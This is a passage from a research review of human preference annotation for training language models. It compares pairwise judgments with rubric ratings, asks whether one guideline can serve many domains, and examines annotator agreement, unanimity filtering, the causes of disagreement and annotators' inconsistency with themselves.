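*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the aesthetic study with the varying tie rates, also found an advantage for comparisons. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, judged 150 paintings on brush technique, color, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. They first scored each painting from 1 to 5 on each of these. After two days' rest, the same people compared the paintings in pairs.

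The specialists' rankings agreed more when they came from comparisons than from ratings. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement between rankings to 1 for identical ones, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. When the researchers converted the ratings into choices between the same pairs of paintings, all five specialists agreed on 28.7% of pairs, compared with 42.4% when they had compared the paintings directly.

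This is partly because people use a scale differently. One specialist's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of scores that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81% among the specialists, even though the researchers had shown everyone reference paintings for each score. Comparing had the largest advantage for overall quality and artistic conception, where a written standard is hardest to apply, and the smallest for color. The specialists had already seen all the paintings before comparing them, which may have helped a little.

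This result is weaker evidence against rubrics than it looks. The specialists used the same five criteria under both methods, so the study tested whether comparing works better than rating, not whether overall judgments work better than itemised ones. An annotator could fill in a rubric by comparing two texts on each criterion, which would combine the benefits of comparison and itemised scoring. Comparisons produced a better order, but only the ratings could place that order on a scale with a fixed meaning, and the researchers combined the two.

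Unlike in the legal study, comparing took much longer than rating. Rating the paintings took about 7 hours in total, and comparing them took about 108. Each choice took only slightly longer than each score, but there were more than twelve times as many choices. Three answers make only three pairs, so the lawyers made as many comparisons as they would have given scores, but ten answers make 45 pairs. At the lawyers' median times, comparing every pair would take longer than scoring every answer if there were six or more answers, although developers can skip some pairs, as the aesthetic study did. Scoring also requires time to write a rubric, which the legal study's timings leave out.

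### An experiment that could decide between the methods

The next step is to repeat the legal experiment in several domains, with rubrics of varied quality. Annotators in each domain would score some tasks and compare answers on others, as the lawyers did. The domains should include some with firm standards, such as code, and some without, such as personal letters. Researchers would need to vary answer length independently of quality from the start, and include answers that are strong in some respects and weak in others.

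For each task, some annotators could use a rubric that an expert wrote quickly, and others one that experts had revised after seeing which criteria failed to separate the answers. *RubricBench* (2026) offers a way to compare the two rubrics, by checking how many items in each match rules that people wrote. Law would be the easiest place to start, because Yang and colleagues have released their answers and judgments, so anyone can apply new rubrics to them.

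If revised rubrics recovered the intended order about as well as comparisons did, the problem in the legal study would be mainly the rubrics supplied. If they still did much worse in every domain, the problem would more likely be adding up separate scores. A third group of annotators should compare answers while consulting the rubric. Yang and colleagues suggest this combination, and *Open Rubric System* (2026) already uses it for training, with language models as judges. If that group did best, developers would have little reason to use only one of the two methods.

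## Whether one set of instructions can serve many domains

A developer who collects comparisons on many subjects has to decide how many guidelines to write. A single guideline costs less to write and revise, and annotators can move between subjects without new training. The case against it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Standards of quality differ by domain.
2. Useful guidance must state the standard.
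3. A standard broad enough to cover every domain is too vague to decide close cases.
4. General material therefore needs many guidelines, or some other method.

Guo and colleagues state the first premise explicitly as a reason that hand-written rules for selecting text transfer poorly between domains. The other steps are inferred, but they would explain why the same researchers could write guidelines for code, mathematics and logic and still call general domains an open problem.

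### The guidelines behind CritiQ

Their three guidelines are short, and they differ in form as well as content:

- For code, annotators get two lists. Bad signs include syntax errors, files that contain only comments or imports, and large amounts of hard-coded data. Good signs include a solution to an algorithm problem, proper comments, and functions that a reader can understand without opening other files.
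- For mathematics, they consider five aspects: logical structure, rigor, teaching value, conceptual depth and technical accuracy.
- For logic, they answer three questions: whether later parts of the text require careful reasoning from earlier parts, whether the reader has to connect several pieces of evidence, and whether clear rational analysis is enough to understand it.

In all three, annotators finish by choosing the better text according to the guideline and their own preferences, or answering C if the two are of similar level.

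The co-authors who served as annotators had bachelor's or master's degrees, several years of programming experience and basic knowledge of mathematics, and they worked without extra pay. Guo and colleagues point out that these annotators had a vested interest in annotating carefully because the results depended on it. The annotators presumably also knew what the guidelines were meant to say, which an outside contractor would have to work out from the text.

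Guo and colleagues don't report how many test pairs they discarded because the three annotators were not unanimous. Results from other projects suggest that the loss could be large. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators who compared lines of reasoning gave the same label to 70 of 100 items, and the three annotators in Lv and colleagues' project agreed on 57.8% of pairs. At those rates, Guo and colleagues would have needed roughly 190 to 230 logic pairs to end up with their 134. The actual discard rates for logic and code would show whether the logic guideline was harder to apply than the code guideline, which someone planning a guideline for general material needs to know.

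The three guidelines also have more in common than the first premise suggests. Educational value for learners is a criterion in two of them, and clear structure is a criterion in all three, because all three are meant to find text worth training a language model on. Under the code guideline, configuration files score lower because they don't help anyone learn programming, but an engineer trying to run the project would want those files most. Standards differ by purpose as well as by domain, and some of the apparent difference between domains may disappear once the purpose is fixed.

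### The logic guideline on ordinary text

The logic pairs came from Zyda-2, a very large collection of general text, so annotators were already applying the logic guideline to general material. But they were using it to find one kind of text, and it would give strange results as a guideline for quality in general.

Suppose text A is a day-by-day diary of a flood and text B explains how to solve a seating puzzle. B wins on all three questions, because the guideline lists simple chronological narrative as a bad sign and nothing in the diary has to be deduced from anything else. B also wins if text A is a poem with several interpretations, because ambiguous literary language is another bad sign. A history with an argument about the flood's causes would do better than the diary, but plain chronicles and poems would rank at the bottom of the collection however good they were. Guo and colleagues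 never proposed using the guideline in this way, and the ranking is sensible for finding text that exercises reasoning.

A different problem appears when both texts are poems, because the guideline then favors the less ambiguous one, which is a poor way to choose between them. Comparisons of chatbot responses mostly have only this second problem, since both responses answer the same request. When annotators select training text, they may have to choose between a poem and a puzzle, so a shared guideline also determines how much each domain is worth, whether or not its writers intended this.

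### Four criteria meant for any text

Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, tried to write criteria that apply to a wide variety of text, require a real understanding of it, and produce few ties. They chose four questions about a pair of texts: which has the more polished and beautiful writing style, which contains more facts and trivia, which has more educational value, and which requires greater expertise to understand.

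Guo and colleagues had a language model apply each question to their test pairs. The table shows how often the model's choice matched the annotators'. TextGrad is an automated method that repeatedly rewrites a prompt to improve its results. Here it produced a separate prompt for each domain.

| Instruction to the model | Code | Mathematics | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt without criteria | 82.0% | 72.9% | 73.0% |
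| Writing style | 73.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| Facts and trivia | 76.4% | 44.3% | 84.3% |
| Educational value | 85.4% | 68.6% | 84.3% |
| Required expertise | 79.2% | 52.9% | 84.3% |
| Prompt written by TextGrad | 72.7% | 78.6% | 75.2% |
| Criteria mined by CritiQ Flow | 89.3% | 84.6% | 88.1% |

The results here support the first premise. Preferring the text with more facts and trivia is a good rule for logic but useless for mathematics, where it matched the annotators on 31 of 70 pairs, no better than chance. None of the four questions beat the plain prompt in mathematics.

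Educational value worked best across the three domains, probably because the annotators' own guidelines for code and mathematics included it. It is therefore a good common criterion for choosing training text. But it would not help anyone choose between two birthday messages, so its success doesn't show that one criterion can serve different purposes.

In logic, three different questions each matched the annotators' choices on exactly 113 of 134 pairs. This could be a coincidence, or most of the pairs may have paired a substantial text with a slight one, in which case almost any serious criterion would lead to the same choice.

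The comparison is also a little unfair to common guidelines, because Guo and colleagues tested the four questions one at a time, while their own method combined the votes of up to 20 criteria. A guideline that used all four questions might have done better than any one of them.

TextGrad's result for code complicates the second premise. Its prompt covered readability, efficiency, maintainability and Python's official style rules, which seem like reasonable criteria for code, but it was nine points worse than a prompt with no criteria. The annotators were looking for files that teach programming, and a tidy file can teach very little. Guidance that sets the wrong standard for the purpose can be worse than none, so writing more guidelines is worthwhile only if somebody checks each one against human choices.

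### Close cases

The third premise is the hardest to test, because researchers tend to check broad criteria on easy pairs. Wettig and colleagues chose easy pairs deliberately because they considered the judgments subjective. For each question, they collected two sets of 40 documents that differed clearly in the relevant quality, and paired every document in one set with every document in the other. A language model chose the same document as the researchers over 97% of the time on three of the questions, and 92% of the time on facts and trivia. These results show that the model could apply the questions to clear cases, but they don't establish whether the questions could settle close ones.

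The researchers also ran a harder test, in which they agreed on a ranking of ten documents by writing style and the model compared all 45 pairs. The model put about 90% of the pairs in the researchers' order (a rank correlation of 0.79). A single broad question can evidently separate texts that differ by degrees, which counts against the premise, but the test covered only ten documents, one quality and a machine judge.

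The results look worse when people are the judges. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), crowdworkers read two conversations with automated assistants and chose the one that the user would find more satisfying. They were to consider helpfulness, tone, responsiveness, clarity and fit with the user's way of communicating, criteria that would suit almost any conversation. Two annotators gave the same answer on 47.4% of pairs, for a kappa of 0.189. Leaving out ties raised agreement to 65.1% and kappa to 0.304. This is roughly what the third premise predicts, but the workers also had to guess what somebody else would like, and a more specific guideline might not have made that much easier.

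Specific rules seem easier to apply. *Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines* (2025) reports how well annotators agreed when they judged learners' chatbot prompts under three kinds of prompting guideline. Kappa was 0.853 for task-specific guidelines, 0.741 for general patterns and 0.703 for guidelines that ChatGPT wrote. Agreement was still good with the general patterns, although the annotators judged single prompts rather than pairs. If a similar gap held for preference comparisons, a common guideline would make judgments somewhat less reliable but not useless.

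The wording of a broad criterion also affects which domains benefit from it. Wettig and colleagues found that "beautiful" favored literary writing and "polished" favored academic writing, so they used both words in their question about style. Adding "trivia" to the question about facts helped the model choose texts about niche topics and fictional worlds.

They then measured the effects on web pages about people and organizations, keeping 10% of the pages, so a topic that the criteria treated neutrally would keep about 10% of its pages. Selecting for educational value kept 16% of the pages about research and universities, but only 6% of those about women's fashion and 6% of those by or about bands. Selecting for required expertise kept 22% of the pages associated with postdoctoral fellows and 6% of those associated with quilters. Wettig and colleagues warn that their ratings do not measure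 the social or literary value of a text. A quilter's page may be an excellent page about quilting, but none of the four questions measures that.

### A shared core with additions

Supporters of common instructions can reply that developers could give all annotators the same core guidelines and add rules for particular subjects, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer3-Preference.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) took this idea much further. Its protocol starts with core principles for everyone and adds guidelines for each category of task, for objective and subjective questions, and for different levels of controversy. A language model then writes a guideline for the individual pair. For two birthday messages, the guideline might be that a detail about the friend counts for more than length. Annotators must use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run any code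 that might be wrong, but they make the final judgment themselves.

One of the resulting reward models, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.3 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open reward model in the comparison had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8. It is hard to tell how much the guidelines contributed, because the models trained on 26 million pairs and language models did nearly all of the labeling. Benchmark scores also don't measure whether two people with the same guideline would have agreed.

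Guidelines for individual pairs could also bias annotators toward the existing labels. Liu and colleagues started from public datasets in which one response in each pair was already marked as better, and the language model received both responses when it wrote the guideline. If it could tell which response had been marked as better, it may have written a guideline that justified that choice, and an annotator who followed the guideline would then confirm it. Annotators could edit the guideline, but they would correct this bias only if they noticed it.

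This approach makes the argument's conclusion much less discouraging, since a language model can write a million guidelines cheaply. But it doesn't refute the argument, because Liu and colleagues covered general material by writing a separate guideline for every pair rather than using a single set of instructions.

Work on rubrics gives better support to a common standard. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Auto-Rubric, a method that learns a small set of criteria from human choices. One of its two sources was the general part of the NVIDIA dataset. After 70 pairs, the method had about 60 criteria, which the researchers grouped under five headings, each with concrete checks. With these criteria, the language model Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% on RewardBench2, a test that covers several subjects, up from about 74.4% without them. A reward model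 of the same size from the Skywork project scored 78.2%.

So a standard learned mostly from general material can improve judgments in other domains, at least for a language model. The model has already learned a good deal about what makes code or mathematics correct, and a general instruction to check for accuracy may be enough to make it use what it learned. The same instruction doesn't help a person who can't read code. The five headings alone might not have worked as well, because the checks are more specific.

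Any scheme with additions for each domain also needs a way to decide which additions apply. A letter contesting a medical bill could go under law, medicine or personal correspondence. If two annotators choose for themselves and each picks the right category nine times in ten, at least one of them will follow the wrong rules on about 19% of pairs. A developer can instead assign the category centrally, as Liu and colleagues did with a language model, so that both annotators follow the same rules even if the category is wrong.

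### A taxonomy of subjects without separate guidance

A taxonomy can also broaden a dataset without changing the instructions. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) took 724 subjects from the catalog of undergraduate programs at Chinese universities and had language models write prompts for each one, with GPT-4 alone writing 27,715 of them. For each prompt, they collected responses from 65 models and chose five that differed from one another. Language models then compared these in pairs and scored them for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness.

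Jin and colleagues applied the same four criteria, with equal weights, to all 724 subjects. They acknowledge that some domains call for different weights, such as more weight on correctness in medicine, but kept the weights equal because they were training general-purpose models. In a hypothetical comparison of two answers about a drug, the first scores 5 for correctness and 8 on each of the other criteria, for an average of 7.25. The second scores 9 for correctness and 6 on the rest, so it averages 6.75 and loses. Doubling the weight of correctness would put the second answer ahead, 7.2 to 6.8.

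Models trained on the TaP dataset mostly did better than models trained on two other Chinese preference datasets. But TaP has over 260,000 comparisons, while the other two have about 17,000 and 11,000, so the result is weak evidence of whether the common criteria were good.

### Agreement by domain

The direct way to test a shared guideline is to measure how often annotators who use it agree in each domain. Few projects report these figures.

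| Project | Material under one guideline | Agreement by domain |
|---|---|---|
| Mikhailov and colleagues | five sources of prompts | none reported |
| Jin and colleagues | 724 university subjects | overall only, 77% to 80% |
| Wang and colleagues | general, STEM, code, other languages | weighted kappa 0.86 to 0.90, after filtering |
| Lv and colleagues | research reports, from law to the arts | kappa 0.35 to 0.50 |

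The dataset in the first row seems to offer little evidence on this question, although its prompts come from five sources. For *Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab*, Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues (2025) had 15 native English speakers compare language models' responses to 125 prompts, 25 from each source. The annotators judged each pair separately on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The researchers report no agreement rate and may not have had the data to calculate one. The annotators completed about 1,300 tasks in total, an average of 87 each, and the dataset contains 1,242 comparisons, so most pairs must have had only one annotator. Four of the five sources are collections of chat prompts, so the dataset does not cover a wide range of domains either.

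In *Modeling human preference*, Butenko describes running this project. The guideline defined each criterion, listed things to look for, and changed as the work went on. Some annotators struggled to judge naturalness because modern chatbots sound so human, so the team told them to watch for stock phrases such as "Certainly!" at the start of an answer. Annotators decided for themselves what mattered most for overall quality. Butenko came to doubt that guidelines could be objective, since the team held too many valid points of view.

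She also reports that annotators on the project had to skip any task that would take over 30 minutes or that required university-level knowledge of a field. The NVIDIA project sent programming tasks to specialists and left out medical and legal advice. If these projects are typical, common guidelines work partly because developers remove the tasks that would be hardest to judge with them.

Jin and colleagues kept such material in, and three doctoral students with research interests in computer science judged 300 of their pairs. Any two students agreed on 76.7% to 80.0% of the pairs, with ties allowed, which is high for such varied subjects. However, many of the choices were probably easy, because the responses came from models of very different strength and the researchers had picked dissimilar responses. The students also had similar training, so they might agree about an answer on nursing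 because none of them could see what was wrong with it.

A breakdown by discipline would not have helped much, because the 300 pairs come to about 25 for each of the 12 disciplines. At 78% agreement, the standard error for 25 pairs is about eight percentage points.

Lv and colleagues' figures are therefore the best available evidence. Their kappas correspond to raw agreement of about 75% for law and regulation and 67% for the arts, if annotators chose each report equally often. The guideline was less reliable for the arts, but agreement was still above the 50% expected by chance. These figures can't show whether a guideline written for the arts would have done better. The argument against a common guideline depends on annotators having disagreed because it was too vague about the arts, but they may instead have disagreed because people's tastes differ, however carefully the instructions are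 worded.

Kappa was 0.52 for responses to people with dementia in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) and 0.71 for lines of reasoning in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, compared with 0.189 for conversations with automated assistants. These differences don't show whether one set of instructions can serve many domains, because each project had its own guideline, annotators and answer options, and any of these could account for them.

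### An experiment on guidelines and domains

To separate the effect of the guideline from the effect of the domain, researchers would have to vary both. They could choose six domains, such as code, law, medicine, history, poetry and personal letters, and randomly assign the annotators in each to one of four instructions:

- a bare question about which text is better
- a common guideline
- the common guideline with a page for the domain
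- a guideline written only for that domain

Every group would judge the same pairs, including many close ones, and the researchers would publish agreement rates calculated before they removed any data. They should recruit annotators who know each domain. Otherwise, an experiment with a page of advice on contract law would partly test whether laypeople can learn contract law from one page.

Such a study would not be very expensive. Detecting a rise in agreement from 70% to 80% takes about 290 pairs per group by the usual statistical standards. With two annotators per pair, six domains and four groups, that comes to 13,920 judgments. At the 10 to 15 minutes per task that Butenko reports and the $15 an hour that her project paid, the study would cost about $35,000 to $52,000. Hiring lawyers and doctors as annotators would raise the cost considerably.

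If the common guideline did as well as the others in every domain, the third premise would be wrong in practice. If the added page closed the gap, developers could keep one core guideline and write the additions, which is manageable. Low agreement about poetry and letters in all four groups would be the least convenient result, since developers would have to decide how to handle honest disagreement instead of rewriting the instructions.

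A fifth group, given a guideline for the wrong domain, would be a useful control. Two people who judge poems by the logic guideline may agree often because both choose the less ambiguous poem. If this group agreed as often as the group with the poetry guideline, the rise in agreement would come from sharing a rule, whether or not the rule was relevant to good poetry.

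## Whether agreement shows that judgments are sound

Developers usually treat agreement as a sign of good data, but whether they should depends on why they asked annotators in the first place. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles:

- **Extension:** annotators apply the developers' own judgment to cases the developers have no time for.
- **Evidence:** annotators supply information that developers lack, either about a fact, such as the right dose of a drug, or about what a community thinks.
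- **Authority:** annotators represent the public and help decide how the system should behave, so developers have reason to follow them even when they disagree.

### When disagreement is an error

If two annotators disagree about which reply better fits a company's preferred tone, at least one of them has misunderstood what the developers want. Likewise, at least one is wrong if they disagree about a drug dose. Agreement is a relevant check in both cases, but the developers also need to compare judgments about tone with their own answers and judgments about doses with a reliable source.

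When annotators report their own community's views, their disagreement is part of what developers want to know. If 60 of 100 people find a song lyric offensive, low agreement accurately reflects that split. Coyne therefore advises against agreement measures here and recommends keeping the percentage instead of a single verdict. But he also suggests asking annotators whether the community would find a text offensive. That question has one right answer, so disagreement about it is error, and his advice against agreement measures works only when annotators give their own views.

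Under the authority model, disagreement is like a split vote. Coyne gives the example of whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. He thinks the public should have a say because declining raises questions of democratic legitimacy, even though the question of who won has a factual answer. Dropping annotators who disagree with the majority would take away their vote. Dropping those who disagree with the developers would be worse, since the group's authority comes from being representative.

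Projects often leave the annotators' role unclear. OpenAI selected InstructGPT annotators partly by their agreement with the researchers, which fits extension. But it also instructed them to make sure outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, without specifying whose idea of harm to use. Coyne suspects that such instructions partly explain the low agreement in many projects. He recommends separate procedures for separate qualities, such as extension for style and evidence for medical facts.

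Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, classify disagreement by the task instead. They treat it as noise when the task has one right answer, such as counting how often a name appears in a document, and as information worth keeping when the task draws on personal experience, such as identifying sexist language. The two approaches conflict when a company has its own policy on sexist language. In Coyne's view, annotators who apply the policy are extending the developers' judgment, and a disagreement is a mistake. That seems right where the policy settles the case, but annotators will still use their own experience where it doesn't.

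Kraus and Kroll also retell a story about UCLA researchers who sorted television programs by type of violence. The researchers focused so closely on agreement that they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Agreement was high, but few viewers would recognize the categories as a description of television violence.

### What unanimity filters out

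Some developers keep only the pairs on which every annotator agrees. Suppose three annotators judge each pair independently and each is right 70% of the time. All three are right on 34.3% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) and all three are wrong on 2.7%, so they agree on 37%. They are right on about 93% of those pairs (34.3/37). A majority vote would keep every pair but be right on only 78%.

The calculation assumes that all pairs are equally hard and that annotators make mistakes independently. Under these assumptions, the trade looks worthwhile if a developer can do without 63% of the data. The table relaxes the assumptions one at a time, using made-up figures.

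| Pairs | Individual judgments that are right | Pairs kept | Right among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alike, 70% right | 70.0% | 37.0% | 92.7% |
| Half easy (90% right), half hard (60% right) | 75.0% | 50.5% | 93.6% |
| Four-fifths ordinary (70% right), one-fifth misleading (10% right) | 58.0% | 44.2% | 62.1% |

In the second row, the labels look just as clean, but the hard pairs have fallen from half of the data to 28%. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs would have few close cases to learn from, and a test made from them would provide little evidence of how the model handles such cases. Guo and colleagues' unanimous test set for CritiQ has this limitation.

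The third row is more worrying because annotators share a misunderstanding on the misleading pairs, such as mistaking a fluent answer for a correct one, and nine out of ten choose the wrong text. Filtering barely improves accuracy and raises the share of misleading pairs from 20% of the data to 33%, because people who share a mistake are often unanimous. Any two annotators also agree more often than in the first row (63% of the time instead of 58%), although they are right less often.

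*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) provides some evidence of such blind spots. The study tested how well specific errors predicted annotators' overall scores for a response. Refusing to answer had the strongest effect, while factual errors and inconsistencies had much weaker effects. The researchers also suspect that annotators form an early impression of a response, which then influences their search for errors.

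Losing hard pairs can also matter for training. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed labels in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps changed a small reward model's preferences 40% of the time, compared with 23% for the 30% with the largest gaps. The model evidently learns a lot from close pairs, which is a reason to keep them if their labels are good and drop them if not. The test exaggerates the danger of bad labels, though, because annotators who guess still get about half of the hard pairs right.

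### Why annotators disagree about responses

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs, each compared by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, each with three to five annotators who scored the two responses separately, so the researchers inferred preferences from the difference in scores. They included judgments that HelpSteer2's creators had filtered out for disagreement.

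Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Annotators preferred different responses in about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs with only ties or slight preferences. The researchers read samples of these pairs and recorded every likely cause of each disagreement, so the columns below add up to more than 100%. The table leaves out three rarer causes.

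| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for instance in poetry | 14% | 22% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects annotators' individual preferences rather than mistakes. In one pair, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one response has 356 words while the other has 53. In another, a user asks the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes what such a server does and the other shows a command prompt, both of which are reasonable readings of the request.

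The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect because the researchers inferred the causes from the texts and didn't ask the annotators. An annotator may have chosen the shorter of two responses because she liked its first sentence, even when the other was seven times as long and length seems the obvious explanation. The researchers also agreed only moderately about the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

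Even so, the disagreements on the list need different remedies. A developer who wants annotators to apply her own judgment can write a rule about length, but if she wants to know how much detail people like, she should leave that disagreement alone. She can replace an ambiguous request with a clearer one and send a possible factual error to an expert.

Ordinary reward models mostly hide these divisions. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict the combined HelpSteer2 scores. The average gap between its scores for two responses was 1.57 points when annotators clearly agreed on a winner, 0.86 when they agreed on a tie, and 1.22 when they were divided. A divided pair therefore looked like a moderately clear win. The researchers found that a model that predicts a range of scores for each response was better at telling divided pairs from agreed ones.

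### People who disagree with themselves

A disagreement between two people can reflect two real preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues raise the more basic question of whether each annotator has a preference at all. They used two existing datasets of ratings on a 100-point scale. Annotators rated chatbots' responses in PRISM and the harmfulness of users' requests in PluriHarms. The researchers used software to find very similar items that the same person had rated, and counted ratings that differed by 15 points or more as inconsistent.

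In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings (19.9%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms. Both figures should be interpreted with some caution.

In PRISM, the prompts were almost always identical, but the responses were identical in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs. In the other 71, the annotator may have changed her rating because the response was different. A robustness check with a much larger pool of similar PRISM prompts gives a rate of about 55%, but this pool probably includes many different responses to the same prompt.

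The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests, and four of these pairs differ in meaning. In one pair, the first request is for a description of children tormenting a cat, and the second is for the cat's injuries and decline over several days. An attentive annotator might well rate the second as much more harmful. By the researchers' own coding, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings differed in the expected direction.

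The remaining three pairs are a better test, because the researchers considered the two versions equally harmful. Across these pairs, 29.2% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 15 points.

| Request | Average rating, version A | Average rating, version B | Differed by more than 15 | Differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 11.0% | 5.0% |
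| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 36.7% | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 41.8% | 24.2% |

One annotator rated the first version of the reactor request 100 and the second 0. The first mentions "boron control systems" and ignoring alarms, while the second mentions "boron levels" and suppressing automatic shutdowns. Someone who knows little about reactors might not realize that the requests are equivalent, so a lack of expertise could partly explain the different ratings.

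### Four types of response

To explain the PRISM inconsistencies, Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were all the same:

- A **non-attitude** (25 cases) is an answer from someone who has no real preference but has to say something. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- A **constructed preference** (14 cases) is one that the annotator forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54 from the same person, who may have found it balanced once and evasive the other time.
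- A **measurement artifact** (4 cases) comes from the rating process. A chatbot merely repeated the user's question, and an annotator rated this 47 on one occasion and 1 on another, probably because she didn't read it properly the first time.
- A **genuine preference** reflects what the annotator values. The single case here was still unsettled, with ratings of 63 and 85 for a response that agreed with a political statement.

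These counts don't show how common each type is in preference data, because the researchers classified only inconsistent answers, which excluded stable preferences. They also had to infer a state of mind from the content. They called all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges non-attitudes because they saw no plausible reason to prefer one rating of a greeting over another. That label may be right, but it follows largely from how they defined the category.

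The data are also ratings, not pairwise choices. An annotator could rate a friendly greeting 50 one day and 100 the next because she uses the scale differently, yet prefer it to a rude one every time. Comparisons avoid this problem, but annotators can still choose inconsistently, as the 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed.

### Whether the inconsistencies matter

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent annotators from PluriHarms flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. In their simulation, groups of five annotators judged each prompt, and a rating of 50 separated harmful from harmless. The more consistent half of annotators also rated prompts 13.2 points higher on average, so the less consistent annotators made the verdicts more lenient.

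However, this measure of consistency compared ratings of different prompts, not repeated ratings of the same prompt. The researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and checked whether each annotator's ratings varied less within a theme than across random sets of her ratings. Suppose one annotator rates every self-harm prompt about 90, while another gives 20 to a question about warning signs and 95 to a request for methods. The first counts as more consistent, although the second may be reading more carefully. This could also explain why "consistent" annotators seemed stricter.

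Some verdicts would change no matter which annotators a developer removed. In the detailed results, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half of the annotators judged, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. Comparing these results with those from randomly chosen halves would show how many of the changes were due to inconsistency.

The simplest objection Ghafouri and colleagues discuss is that inconsistent annotators aren't paying attention. They reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) offers some support from a different task, rating how similar two responses were. Annotators gave identical responses the top score in 46 of 48 checks, but when they saw ordinary pairs again in reverse order, they repeated only 53 of 72 ratings exactly. Still, passing an easy check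 doesn't prove that someone reads every item carefully, and the annotator who gave 47 to a repeated question evidently didn't.

Another reply is that better statistical models can account for the noise, for instance by estimating how reliable each annotator is. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models are available, but argue that developers should treat the types of response differently, discarding non-attitudes but improving the question when people construct their preferences. Better models would also need the same repeated items that the critics want, because an even split looks the same whether annotators were guessing or had opposite preferences.

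The strongest reply is that errors average out. The app request supports this, because 22% of annotators changed their rating by more than 30 points but the average moved by only 1.1. The reactor request counts against it, because the average rating moved by 15 points. Averaging also requires enough judgments per pair, and many projects collect only one.

Wu's experiments show that even random errors can do damage that developers fail to notice. Reversing 10% of the labels at random lowered a small reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. But the average gap between its scores for the better and worse responses halved once about 16% of the labels were wrong. For a larger model, the gap halved at about 33%. With half of the labels reversed, choosing the highest-scoring of 64 responses was no better than choosing at random, although the model's own scores suggested a steady improvement.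 A developer should look at score gaps as well as accuracy, and preferably compare the model with one trained on labels she trusts.

### Checks for particular faults

No single check detects every fault. Most of the pairings in the table follow Ghafouri and colleagues. The last row is an addition, because none of their consistency checks can detect a mistake that everyone makes every time.

| Fault | Check |
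|---|---|
| Careless reading | include items with an obvious answer |
| No stable preference | show the same pair again in a later session |
| Choosing by position | show the pair again in reverse order |
| Sensitivity to wording | ask about the same content in different words |
| Different ideas of what a criterion means | interview annotators and compare groups |
| A mistake that everyone shares | compare with independently verified answers |

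Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. This is cheap. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to identify someone who answers at random but not to rank the other annotators, because the standard error from 20 repeats is about ten percentage points for an annotator whose long-run rate of repeating her choices is 70%.

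Reworded items take more care, because a small change can alter the question. Asking whether a response is "accurate and complete" instead of "accurate" adds a second criterion, so an annotator who changes her answer isn't being inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that a skilled writer could produce 1,000 reworded pairs in two to four hours, but that allows at most about 14 seconds per pair, so the work surely takes longer.

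For important datasets, they propose interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they understand the criteria. Wu's study of human annotators gives a reason to be careful with such interviews. Fifty people chose between pairs of responses and then explained their choices, but on 200 occasions the explanation page showed the response they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. They did not report the switch in 91% of these cases. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other response as specific and accurate, although it said that Lucifer was a planet.

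This suggests that annotators' explanations are poor evidence of why they chose as they did. It doesn't mean that 91% of the original choices were arbitrary, because the page no longer showed both responses and people may have trusted it. An interviewer would probably learn more by asking annotators what "helpful" means and how it applies to a new pair than by asking them to justify an old choice.

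### What would settle the dispute

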